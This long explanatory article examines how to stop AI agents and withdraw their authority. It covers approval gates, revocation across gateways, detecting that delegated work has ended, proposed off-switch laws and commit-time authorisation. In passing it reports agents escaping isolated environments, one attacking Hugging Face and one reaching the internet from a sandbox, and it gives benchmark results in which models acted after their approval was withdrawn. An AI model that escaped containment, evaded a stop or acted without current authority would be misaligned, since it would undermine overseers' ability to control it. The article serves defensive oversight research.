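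These rules fall slightly short of the four promises. The gate cannot recall an action it has already released, as Khan acknowledges, so a payment released just before a cancellation may land just after it. The order to cancel is also a message, and the fence does not exist until that message reaches the gate. The rule against repeats can also keep an action from ever happening. The gate records the release before the tool acts, so if the tool crashes in between, the gate will reject the retry. Because this is at-most-once execution, a person or a second program needs to look for released actions that never took place.

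### The condition that nothing goes round the gate

Everything above holds only if every effect passes through the gate, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect an email tool to the gate, that tool can still send email during a pause or after a rejection or cancellation, and the gate will have no record of it.

The simplest way to meet the condition is to wrap each tool in code that checks the gate before the tool runs. Khan's wrapper takes 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript, and needs no changes to the frameworks. Finding every tool that can change something is more work, and may take a long time in a big company's software. Khan supplies a program that looks for unwrapped calls, but it misses calls inside other people's libraries.

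A stronger method uses the operating system. On Linux, an operator can block every network connection from the tool's process except the one to the gate. A tool that someone forgot to wrap then fails with an error on first use, which is inconvenient but safe. Khan ran the five Python frameworks under this restriction, and the gate still worked and the system refused unwrapped connections. Those tests used harmless local effects. The restriction would also block a tool from reaching a real payment service, so a working deployment would need another program to send released requests there.

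Network rules do not cover a tool that writes to a shared folder or passes data to another program on the same machine. Khan found three such routes open and closed them all by also restricting the system calls the process could make. Even so, the operator still has to arrange and maintain complete mediation. A more capable agent does not help with this, and the arrangement matters more when the agent is good at finding alternative routes to a goal.

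### What Khan verified, and what the gate costs

Khan proved that a mathematical model of the gate's rules never releases a rejected action, anything from a cancelled run, or the same action twice, and that it holds every action that needs approval until someone approves it. The proof covers any number of runs and actions. An exhaustive search of a small version of the model, with nearly 75 million states, also found no violation. To check that the program matches the model, Khan fed both the same 12 million random operations and found no difference.

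The effort exposed two errors in early versions. In one, a tool could get a held action released by resubmitting it without the approval flag, and the supervisor's approval would then release it again. The proofs do not cover the wrapper, the operating system or the judgement of whoever approves the action.

In the live tests with parallel plans, 215 of 1,200 runs took a consequential action during the pause without the gate, and none did with it. Khan designed the gate around these failures, so the result is reassuring but not surprising. The gate also let legitimate work through in 20 shop tasks from τ-bench, where every approval was granted immediately and it released all 20 changes that the agent requested. It added a median of about 1.1 milliseconds per change, in tasks that lasted more than half a minute.

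The gate is slower when its decisions must survive a crash, because it has to save each one to disk before responding. That took roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds at the median, and one gate could handle about 12,000 requests a second with 128 programs sending them at once. For almost any action that deserves a human's approval, these delays are trivial compared with the time the human takes.

Reduced availability is the more serious drawback. If a tool cannot reach the gate it must not act, so a broken gate stops every agent that depends on it. Khan also built a version with three copies of the gate, all running on one computer. When the lead copy was killed in a test, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still blocked a repeat of an action that the first had released. With an artificial network delay of 10 milliseconds per round trip, a request to this version took about 21 milliseconds.

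If a supervisor never answers, the action stays on hold indefinitely. Khan's remedy is a separate timer that rejects the action after a set period. This works for a refund, which someone can request again the next day, but much less well for an urgent repair to a hospital's computer system. In that case, the operator has to decide beforehand whether silence should count as a refusal.

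## Permissions withdrawn at many gateways: knowing that an agent has lost its access

Khan's gate is one program, so an order to cancel only has to reach one place. A larger system may have many gateways, which are servers that sit between agents and tools and check whether an agent may make each request. Each gateway can keep its own copy of an agent's permissions, because asking a central server about every call is slow and stops all work whenever that server fails. An overseer can stop an agent by withdrawing its permissions, but the withdrawal has to reach every copy.

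The overseer wants the agent to lose its access everywhere, and wants to know when that has happened. Knowing matters because an overseer who wrongly believes the agent has stopped will not take further steps to stop it.

### Six stages of a withdrawal

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the withdrawal of permissions into six stages. The issuer, the server that grants permissions, sends the withdrawal order to receivers, and each receiver passes it on to its own group of gateways.

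| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the withdrawal | The order may never leave the issuer |
| C1 | The issuer's sending software has saved the order in a queue | The order may stay in the queue |
| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged the order | The receiver may fail before saving it |
| C3 | The receiver has verified the order and saved it | The gateways may not have it |
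| C4 | Every gateway has saved the order and returned a receipt | A call that a gateway accepted earlier may still take effect |
| C5 | Records kept at the tools show no forbidden effect during a set period | A later call, or a gateway missing from the list, may cause one |

The withdrawal is complete if C0 holds and if C4 and C5 hold for every gateway on the list. C1 to C3 show only that the order is making progress.

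Liu and colleagues prove that no evidence up to C3 can show that access has ended. In each of two possible runs, the issuer sends the same order and the receivers save it. In the first, every gateway gets the order and refuses the agent's calls. In the second, the link between one receiver and one gateway fails just after the receiver saves the order, so that gateway still has its old copy of the permissions and one of the agent's calls takes effect.

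Software that has evidence only from stages C0 to C3 gives the same answer in both runs, because that evidence is identical. Answering "complete" would be wrong in the second run, but software that never gives that answer cannot confirm completion in the first. Better software would still need a receipt from the gateway or an extra assumption, such as a limit on how long orders take to arrive.

This is one case of a general theorem. *How Processes Learn* (Chandy and Misra, 1985) proves that if a gateway lacks the order and the overseer later knows that the gateway has it, the gateway must have sent the overseer a message in between, directly or through others. The theorem assumes a model without clocks, so it does not cover leases, which use clocks and need no such message.

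### The gateway experiment

Liu and colleagues then did the second run with real software. They used 16 machines in one Amazon cloud region, eight of them as gateways. Keycloak, an open-source program that manages logins and permissions, issued the orders. Receiver A served four gateways and receiver B served the other four. Another machine sent 225 calls through the gateways. Each call would create either a file or a database row, and the researchers counted these themselves rather than relying on the gateways' replies.

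To create the fault, the researchers added a firewall rule that blocked only receiver B's messages to its gateways. B could still receive orders, and its gateways could still accept calls and pass them to the tools. Each of 30 blocks included a normal withdrawal, a withdrawal with the fault, and a recovery after the researchers removed the rule. They ran all the blocks on one deployment and then again on a second, which they had set up separately.

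Receiver B acknowledged and saved the order in every block on both deployments, yet 112 of the 225 calls (49.78 per cent) took effect during the fault. None took effect under normal delivery or after recovery.

The layout fixed that fraction in advance, because receiver B's four gateways handled exactly 112 of the calls. The fraction therefore can't be used to estimate how often such faults occur, even with 60 identical blocks. The experiment does show that a system can report a withdrawal as delivered and saved while half its gateways still let the agent in.

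The system may not resend the order automatically. In a smaller test, Keycloak recorded an order as delivered once the receiver had acknowledged it, and no longer held it for collection. A system that relies on acknowledgements then has nothing to trigger a retry, so missing receipts from the gateways must trigger it instead.

The researchers also tested a live GPT-4.1 mini agent on ten tasks from MCPMark, a public benchmark of tool use. They withdrew its permissions just after its first tool call, before it saw the result. With normal delivery, the agent made 31 further calls over 20 runs, and the gateway refused them all. With the fault, it made 344 further calls over 20 runs, and all of them went through, causing 145 effects.

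The two totals differ partly because an agent whose calls fail may soon give up. The agent also succeeded in only 4 of its 60 runs, so the 145 effects are a poor guide to what a competent agent would do with the same access. But a better model could not have inferred the withdrawal from its tool results, since a gateway with an old copy responds as if nothing had changed. Telling the agent directly would help, but *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) points out that a withdrawal can come after the last thing the agent sees, so the service must check as well.

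Liu and colleagues provide a monitor that combines the gateways' receipts with the records of effects. If a forbidden call goes through and the missing receipt arrives later, the monitor still reports a violation. They compared it with two simpler rules on eight prepared cases, only one of which was a complete withdrawal. Accepting C3 as completion gave the wrong answer in seven cases. Requiring every gateway's receipt gave the wrong answer in five, including three in which a forbidden call had already gone through. The monitor was right in all eight, but its designers wrote the cases, so the results illustrate the simpler rules' errors without measuring how common they are.

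### Work that outlives the agent

Refusing an agent's new calls is not enough if its earlier calls have left work behind. A long-running agent may have queued jobs, set timers, and passed credentials to other programs. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a counterexample showing that the usual signs that such an agent has stopped can be wrong.

For example, Alice authorises an agent to book travel. The agent places a hold on a hotel room and puts a job in another company's queue to confirm the room later. Alice then changes her mind. The booking service acknowledges her request to cancel, the issuer revokes the agent's token (the credential it presents with each request), and the agent's process exits. Ten minutes later, a worker program takes the job from the queue and confirms the room, because the queue accepted the job before Alice withdrew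 her permission and nothing checks the token again.

All three signs were accurate, but each covered only part of the system.

| Sign | What it shows | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges a cancellation | It has accepted the request to cancel | The work itself, and any tasks it has handed on |
| The process exits | One program has ended | Jobs, timers and credentials held elsewhere |
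| The issuer revokes the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other credentials derived from it, and work already accepted |
| One service has no work left | That service is clear | Messages on their way from other services |

Shutting down the worker would prevent the booking, but the worker may also be doing jobs for Bob, who has given his own permission. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) therefore requires a revocation to name the withdrawn delegation and to leave running any agent that has another valid source of authority. However, a worker left running for Bob could still finish Alice's job. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, Alice's job can continue only if Bob's permission is sufficient on its own, and only after a fresh check that records the change of authority.

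Zhu and Wang call their goal root-scoped quiescence. The "root" is the source of authority, here Alice's permission. The system reaches quiescence when that permission can no longer cause new effects, even if the worker is still running Bob's jobs.

### Why every part can be idle while the whole is not

Asking every service whether it has any of Alice's work left can miss a job that moves between services. One service can truthfully report that it has nothing waiting to go out just before it sends a job, and the service receiving it can truthfully report that it has nothing coming in just before the job arrives.

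Computer scientists call the general problem termination detection. *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman, 2026) defines a computation as finished when every machine is idle and no messages are in transit. The second condition is hard to check because nobody can inspect all the machines and links at once.

Chandy and Lamport (1985), in *Distributed Snapshots*, illustrate this with two machines that pass a single item back and forth. While the first machine holds the item, an observer correctly records that the link between the machines is empty. The first machine then sends the item, and the observer correctly records that neither machine has it. Together, the records show no item anywhere, although it was on the link when the observer checked the machines.

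In one solution, each machine sends a marker along its outgoing links as soon as it has recorded its own state. The receiving machine records its own state when the marker arrives, if it hasn't already, and adds any messages that arrived on that link after it recorded its state but before the marker. If links deliver messages in order, the combined record includes every message that was in transit.

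*Termination detection for diffusing computations* (Dijkstra and Scholten, 1979) gives a way to detect that a job has finished when it spreads by delegation, as when an agent gives tasks to other agents. Every machine that receives a message must eventually send a signal back to the sender. A machine that receives work holds back its last signal until it has finished its own part and has received signals for all the work it delegated. The whole job is over when the machine that started it has received a signal for every message it sent.

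Simply counting messages is less reliable. Suppose a coordinator passes a counter around services A, B and C, in that order, and each idle service adds the number of messages it has sent minus the number it has received. The total can return to zero while work continues:

1. A is idle and has sent and received nothing, so the counter leaves A at 0.
2. C sends a job to A. A starts work and sends part of it to B.
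3. B finishes its part and becomes idle. It has received one message and sent none, so the counter falls to −1.
4. C is idle and has sent one message, so the counter returns to 0 while A is still working.

Safra's algorithm, which Fokkink and colleagues describe, catches this error by marking every service that has received a message since the counter last visited it. B is marked, so the coordinator has to send the counter round again.

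### What a certificate of quiescence needs

Zhu and Wang apply the same idea to permissions. In their protocol, software can certify that Alice's permission has no remaining effect only if it has all of the following:

1. A complete list of the services and links that work under her permission could reach.
2. A cut, which is a single permanent record at the issuer that retires the permission. From then on, nobody can issue or delegate new authority under it. The cut also fixes the list of messages already sent under it.
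3. A fence at every service that can cause an effect, which refuses any later request under the retired permission.
4. An exact account of the messages on the fixed list. Each has its own identifier and exactly one outcome: a listed service accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.

The identifiers prevent the error in the counting example, because one message cannot cancel out another. Every job that a service accepted must also be finished, closed or transferred to another valid permission.

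The issuer cannot make its cut at the same instant as every service puts up its fence, so a hotel may accept Alice's booking after the cut but before its fence is in place. The certificate allows this if the hotel supplies a receipt for the booking. Alice gets a guarantee that nothing new will happen at the listed services, and a record of what they accepted after she withdrew permission but before their fences went up. The certificate does not cover undoing those bookings.

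Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol never issues a false certificate if its assumptions hold. They also tested a small local version on 17 scripted cases. When the software only cancelled the work, a late effect went through in both trials. With a cut but no fence, it went through in the single trial. With a cut and a fence, the fence blocked it in both trials. These results show that the fence is what stops late effects, but the tests involved no outside service. To use the protocol, hotels, banks and email companies would all have to build these fences and issue these receipts.

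The complete list may be the hardest requirement to meet. A capable model could help by searching logs for forgotten timers and credentials, but finding no more does not prove that none exist.

### Stopped, not stopped, or cannot be determined

Zhu and Wang's software returns one of three results. It returns "stopped" only when it has every item of evidence, and "not stopped" when it has found a particular job, message or effect that proves the permission is still active, even if other evidence is missing. Otherwise, it reports that the outcome cannot be determined.

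A more capable program would still need the third answer. Suppose one of the services can neither list its outstanding work nor install a fence. In one run, the service has no work left. In another, it holds a delayed job that will charge Alice's card tomorrow. All the other evidence is the same in both runs, so a program that answers "stopped" on that evidence is wrong in the second run, and one that never answers "stopped" fails to recognise that work has stopped in the first.

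Crashed machines raise a similar difficulty. *On Detecting Termination in the Crash-Recovery Model* (Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal, 2007) considers a system in which only one machine still has work, and that machine crashes. If it never restarts, the computation is over, so a correct detector must announce this at some time *t*. A second run is identical until *t*, but then the machine restarts and resumes its work. The detector has the same evidence at *t* in both runs, so it makes the same announcement in the second, where it is wrong. No detector can succeed unless it can tell a temporary crash from a permanent one.

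Freiling and colleagues show that a weaker guarantee is possible, under which the detector makes only a finite number of false announcements. This requires that every machine eventually stays up or stays down, and that the detector eventually has correct information about which machines are up. They recommend this guarantee where a false announcement affects only performance. It suits payments badly because an overseer cannot tell whether the latest announcement is false.

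A fence can make it less important whether the machine restarts. If the machine saved the fence to disk before it crashed, it will reject the old work after a restart. If it was already down when the order went out, it can still be safe if it must fetch the current permissions before doing anything else. Without either protection, waiting longer does not justify changing the answer to "stopped".

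### The price of an unreachable gateway

An order withdrawing permissions may still reach a gateway by another route when the usual one fails. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways and blocked the usual route to a fifth of them. When gateways checked a shared log every ten seconds, each let through about 51 calls on average under withdrawn permissions. When the issuer sent orders directly and gateways could also get missing orders from one another or from a log, the average fell below one. This took about eight messages per gateway instead of six. With half the routes blocked, it took 9.5, more than the limit the researchers had set in advance.

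The improvement depended on the simulation leaving a second route open. No protocol can deliver an order to a gateway that no message can reach. Such a gateway must either keep using its old copy, which leaves the withdrawn agent with access, or refuse requests it cannot check, which also shuts out agents with valid permissions. In the same simulation, legitimate users lost a fifth of their access when gateways checked every request and refused whenever the check failed. Each of these gateways also needed 600 messages. With a lease, the gateway uses its old copy for a limited time and then refuses requests it cannot check.

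Liu and colleagues suggest that, while receipts are missing, a high-impact job could pause, send its calls through an immediate permission check, or end the affected part of its work. An overseer may also be able to block access at the tool behind the gateway. A bank, for example, could refuse every payment request from that gateway, although this would also stop the other agents that use it.

The operator can make a different choice for each kind of action. A gateway that has lost contact might still allow agents to read weather forecasts but refuse all payments. The operator has to set these rules before the link fails, because the gateway cannot receive new ones afterwards.

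## Laws that require an off-switch

A company that deploys an agent can decide how slow or incomplete a stop it will accept, even though other people may suffer the damage. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States want to set a minimum standard for stopping agents. A law can make a company build a stop mechanism, keep staff on duty to use it, and pay for delays. But it can't give the company information that has not reached it, and a duty that depends on such information will lead to violations or false reports.

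### What the measures ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a water supply. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that such provisions rarely specify what counts as a safe state. An agent that manages a town's water may be safe to halt between two valve changes but not during one.

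In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. The bill would apply to companies that offer others access to a very large AI system and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A system counts as very large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to stop inference (the model's generation of output), cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down.

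California's measure is an executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September 2026. According to *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026), it gave experts two months to recommend changes to state law, including an off-switch for frontier models. The order does not itself require a switch. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the recommendations that followed in November.

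| Measure | Who could order a stop | Of what | How fast | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | A high-risk AI system | No time limit | The article specifies none |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | A covered company's model, some or all access to it, or the whole system | "As soon as practicable" | The company's confirmation, then a government audit or inspection |
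| California's order and recommendations | State officials | AI systems they consider dangerous | Immediately | Continuing checks by an independent organisation |

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a narrower duty in the AI Emergency Button Act. The act would require companies to build an emergency off-switch for superintelligent models, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. The companies would keep control of the switch, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, so the decision to use it would be made by a company that would lose revenue by doing so.

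None of these measures yet gives anyone the power to stop an AI system. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and Senator Rand Paul objected on 16 September (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*). California's recommendations need legislation to take effect.

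Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act and wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it doesn't pass by then, the bill lapses in January and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if they won, as Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

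### The two-and-a-half-hour stop

On 20 September 2026, two days after Newsom signed the order, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have had no internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. According to Stan, staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

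This was a failure of engineering and organisation, and no theorem made it unavoidable. The alert had arrived, a person had seen it, and OpenAI controlled the run. If the run had depended on a 30-second lease that software renewed only while no alert was open, it would have ended within about half a minute of the alert without anyone having to decide. However, every false alarm would also interrupt training, which is expensive when thousands of chips stand idle.

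The September incident is also evidence that voluntary measures can fall short. In July, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced stronger controls in August. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company again paused training of its most advanced models after the September incident, which it said had "exposed a gap" in its network controls.

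The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have shortened the delay. The bill requires the ability to stop a system, which OpenAI had, since its staff stopped the run. It sets no time limit, although the Secretary's rules might add one. It also excuses a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it, and an automatic stop that fails to trigger could well count as such a defect.

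The emergency power might not have applied either. The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as unintended behaviour that kills ten people or a system that interferes with its own shutdown. The definition excludes anything that happens in structured testing. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* notes that an event like the Hugging Face attack therefore wouldn't seem to trigger the power. A lawyer could argue that an agent attacking another company's computers has left the test, but the bill doesn't settle the question. Its sponsors could close the gap by ending the exclusion once an agent affects anything outside the test environment.

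### The case for a legal off-switch

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most powerful models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The last restrictions ended on 1 July. Citing this episode, Lieu objects that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that defined no risk thresholds and left them no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider intermediate steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version.

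Intermediate steps are feasible only with preparation. A company can cut off one group of users only if it already knows who belongs to that group. Anthropic lacked that information in June. Unlike the fate of a request lost in the network, it was something the company could have collected beforehand, though its users would have lost some privacy.

Perez makes a broader case for legislation, based on some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents independently, under rules Perez had fixed in advance. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents Perez kept, nobody stopped the system. That figure is a poor estimate of how often people fail to stop AI systems, because people may never report a fault they stop within seconds.

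When a stop was possible but did not happen, Perez attributes the failure mostly to a lack of legal authority or institutions for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly to a lack of technical means for physical harms and for agents. If that is right, giving an official the power to order a stop will do little about agents unless the law also makes companies build and test the means to carry it out. Perez examined forty legal instruments and policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may start again.

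### Why a switch may not be enough

Perez compares four kinds of stop. The simplest is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press. A chemical plant has to shut down in sequence, and a railway has to stop as a network. Several companies may each control part of an agent's operation, so activity may continue elsewhere after one of them stops, and a capable system may also try to evade the stop.

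Even the simplest off-switch can fail to prevent harm. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The stop button was marked, and anyone was allowed to press it. As with OpenAI's alert, there was evidence of danger and a way to stop, but the evidence didn't lead anyone to stop soon enough.

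In other cases the evidence is missing. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. During those four days, a Secretary with full emergency powers would not have known which company to order to stop. Hugging Face could act because it controlled the machines under attack, and barriers against agents have to be placed there too.

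Stan cites experts from a Bloomberg report who raise a different difficulty. Large models run in data centres around the world, designed so that no single failure stops the service, and the company may not control all of them. Where the company controls the servers, shutting the model down is the problem of withdrawing permissions at many gateways, and leases can limit how long any server keeps running. An order to the company may achieve little if other people control the servers. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or a thief has copied them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and the company cannot switch it off.

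Shutting down a model can also do harm. Paul objected to Kennedy's bill because Congress might kill innovation by acting before it understood the technology. A more immediate danger is that hospitals or power companies may depend on the model that an official shuts down. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. The order stays in force meanwhile, which is sensible if the danger is real, but a mistaken order could leave customers without the model for up to a week.

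### Which duties a company can meet

Jason Goldman, one of California's advisers, counts "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in the field (*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, Governor of California, 2026). The answer depends on what the law means by "shut down". A company can stop its own servers and check that they have stopped, but it has much less control over the effects of requests that agents have already sent to banks, hotels and email providers.

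| Possible duty | Can the company meet it? | Condition or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new actions within a set time | Yes | Every action must pass a gateway or tool that the company controls |
| Use permissions that lapse unless renewed | Yes | A broken link will sometimes stop useful work |
| Hold regular stop drills | Yes | Drills take staff time and interrupt work |
| List the requests that may still take effect | Yes | The harness must save each request before sending it |
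| Report "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot be determined" | Yes | The law must accept the third answer |
| Stop all effects instantly | No | The order takes time to arrive, and requests already sent may still take effect |
| Prove that nothing further will happen | No, if the agent has used services that can neither list nor refuse its work | The company sees the same evidence whether or not a delayed job remains |

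A better model can help with several of the duties in the table. It may detect a dangerous alert sooner, bring a half-finished job to a safer state, or find forgotten timers, but it cannot meet either of the last two duties.

Writing an impossible duty into law would do more harm than leaving it out. Suppose a statute fines any company that fails to certify within a day that its agent can cause no further effects, and one of the agent's requests went to a service that provides no way to check whether it still holds a delayed job, such as a payment. If the company certifies, it avoids the fine and will usually turn out to be right. If it admits that it doesn't know, it is fined. Companies will therefore certify, and the regulator will relax even when a delayed payment is still on its way.

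The law should therefore accept "cannot be determined" as an answer, with conditions that prevent companies from using it as an excuse. The law could require the company to name each service that has not responded, list the requests it sent to that service, and report daily until every request is settled. The regulator would then know which services to contact.

The AI Kill Switch Act avoids the worst of this problem because the company has to confirm only that it has carried out the order. If the order is to stop inference, the company can confirm this truthfully from its own records, and an inspector can check. But that confirmation is evidence only about the model, not about the agent's effects. A customer's harness may have sent a payment a moment earlier, and may be set to switch to another company's model when the first stops responding. An official who takes the confirmation to mean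 that the agents have stopped would make the same mistake as an overseer who treats receipt of a withdrawal order as proof that the withdrawal is complete.

Drills deserve more attention than the bill gives them. California's proposal for continuing independent checks is better on this point, if the checks include real stops. An inspector could trigger an alert at night without warning, measure the time until every gateway refuses a test request, and then repeat the drill with the automatic stop switched off. The second drill tests the situation OpenAI faced in September. A stop that works in a drill may not work during a network failure, but if it takes two and a half hours in a drill, the company has a reason to fix it before an emergency.

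### Duties on everyone else

A legislature, unlike an operator, can also bind the services that receive an agent's requests. Perez proposes requiring a working means of interruption at every point where someone could halt an agent, and creating an emergency power to order a stop in the infrastructure that agents run on. A law could, for instance, require payment companies to accept a notice that an agent has lost its authority, refuse its later requests, and report which earlier ones they had accepted. It would then be possible to prove that nothing further will happen at those companies, because the missing information would exist and someone would have a duty to send it.

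The law would burden many businesses that have no part in building AI. Each would need a way to recognise agents and to reject forged notices, since a competitor could use a false stop order to disrupt its business. Services abroad might ignore the law, and an agent can send a request across a border in a fraction of a second. Perez therefore adds a second set of duties for cases where the stop fails, including fallbacks that do not depend on AI. For example, a hospital that can schedule operations on paper can keep working if nobody manages to stop an agent, or if an official stops the wrong one.

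## An approval withdrawn before the action: keeping permissions consistent

A law can require a payment company to refuse an agent that has lost its authority, but the company must still check that authority at the right moment and against up-to-date records.

Suppose a manager approves an agent's plan to release a new version of a website. The agent reads the approval at 10:00 and begins preparing. The manager withdraws the approval at 10:02, but the agent publishes at 10:04. The files and the target haven't changed, so a check on the files passes, and the release succeeds without anyone's permission. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, because a fact that was true at the check had changed by the time of the action.

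In many ordinary tasks, something an agent has checked could change before the agent acts on it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 simulated banking, travel and office tasks that needed at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call depended on information from an earlier call still being true.

### Approvals that did not cover the action

Santos-Grueiro's July 2026 study, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories (public notices of a flaw and its repair) from the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five of the advisories, something changed between the approval and the action. OpenClaw, for example, would run an approved script even after somebody had rewritten it, and a queued action even after the operator had tightened the policy.

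In the other twelve advisories, nothing changed after the approval, which had never covered what the product did. Cursor showed users a command but hid some of its arguments. OpenClaw let approval for a command in one directory cover the same command in another. A more recent copy of the approval would not have helped, because the product failed to compare its request with exactly what the user had approved. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show ways approvals can fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

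### What five models did after a change

Santos-Grueiro also gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the simulated owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent received either no signal, a notice with the result of its preparation, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without authority.

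| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's filters refused some of the requests.

A notice almost eliminated the problem for GPT, Fable and Sonnet. Most of Qwen's remaining failures occurred when it requested the change together with the preparation, before a notice could arrive. With the status tool, the models differed largely in judgement. GPT used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in only 12. Training could probably narrow that gap.

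Judgement also mattered in some of the 36 runs without a signal. In 14 of them, the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary reading tools, but Sonnet still completed the action without authority in 9 and GPT in 8. In the other 22, the agent could not have discovered the change with any of its tools.

LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause an action until a person approves it, and then runs the action without checking whether the facts have changed. Santos-Grueiro altered the facts during this pause in 23 runs, and all 28 pending changes went through without authority. The model takes no turn between the approval and the action, so a more capable model could not have prevented this.

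Benchmarks can miss actions taken after approval is withdrawn. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the agent's authority just before its first change to the database. Every model except Qwen still made the change in all three tasks, and the official scorer gave full marks each time because it compares only the database's final contents.

### Checking at the moment of the effect

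Rechecking an approval just before acting shortens the gap between the check and the action but does not close it. Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of tool calls so that the second followed the first without waiting for the model, which cut the average gap in one test from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. A withdrawal can still arrive in that time. When Santos-Grueiro timed withdrawals to fall just after a repeated check, all 15 requests went through.

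To close the gap, the service has to check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step, such as a single database transaction. Santos-Grueiro calls this commit-time authorisation. The approval must still be in force and cover this exact change. The service must also confirm that the facts behind the approval still hold, that any prerequisite steps are complete, and that nobody has cancelled the run.

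All the evidence that an action is permitted must come from the same approval. Suppose Ana approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8, and Ben approves the change for that version but later withdraws his approval. A check that tests each condition separately might find one approval in force (Ana's) and one for the current version (Ben's) and allow the change, even though no approval in force covers version 8.

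With the full check, no unauthorised change took effect in the tests. That follows from the design, since the service and the scoring program applied the same rule, but the tests also show how agents respond to a refusal. In two programming tasks, agents had to fix a bug and then publish the code. For 12 releases by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, the owner had silently withdrawn approval. The service published all 12 when it checked only the state of the code, and none when it used the full check. In 11 of the 12 refused runs, the agent then followed a suggestion in its instructions and published to a test site, for which it had separate permission.

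One transaction is not enough when the approval and the money are in different companies' databases. The approval service can instead issue a single-use reservation for one exact payment, which the bank uses up in the same transaction that makes the payment. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the payment can happen no later than τ + 2ε seconds after the reservation was issued. This guarantee is weaker because the payment can still go through even if the overseer withdraws the approval during that time.

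A shorter reservation reduces this risk but makes more legitimate requests fail. With 16 programs changing separate records at once, 95.5 per cent of changes finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, and all finished within one second. The whole sequence typically took about 50 milliseconds when the system was not busy.

### Out-of-date information that does no harm

A strict check can also refuse a safe action. When the 16 programs all tried to change the same record, one succeeded and the other 15 failed because its change created a new version of the record that their approvals did not cover.

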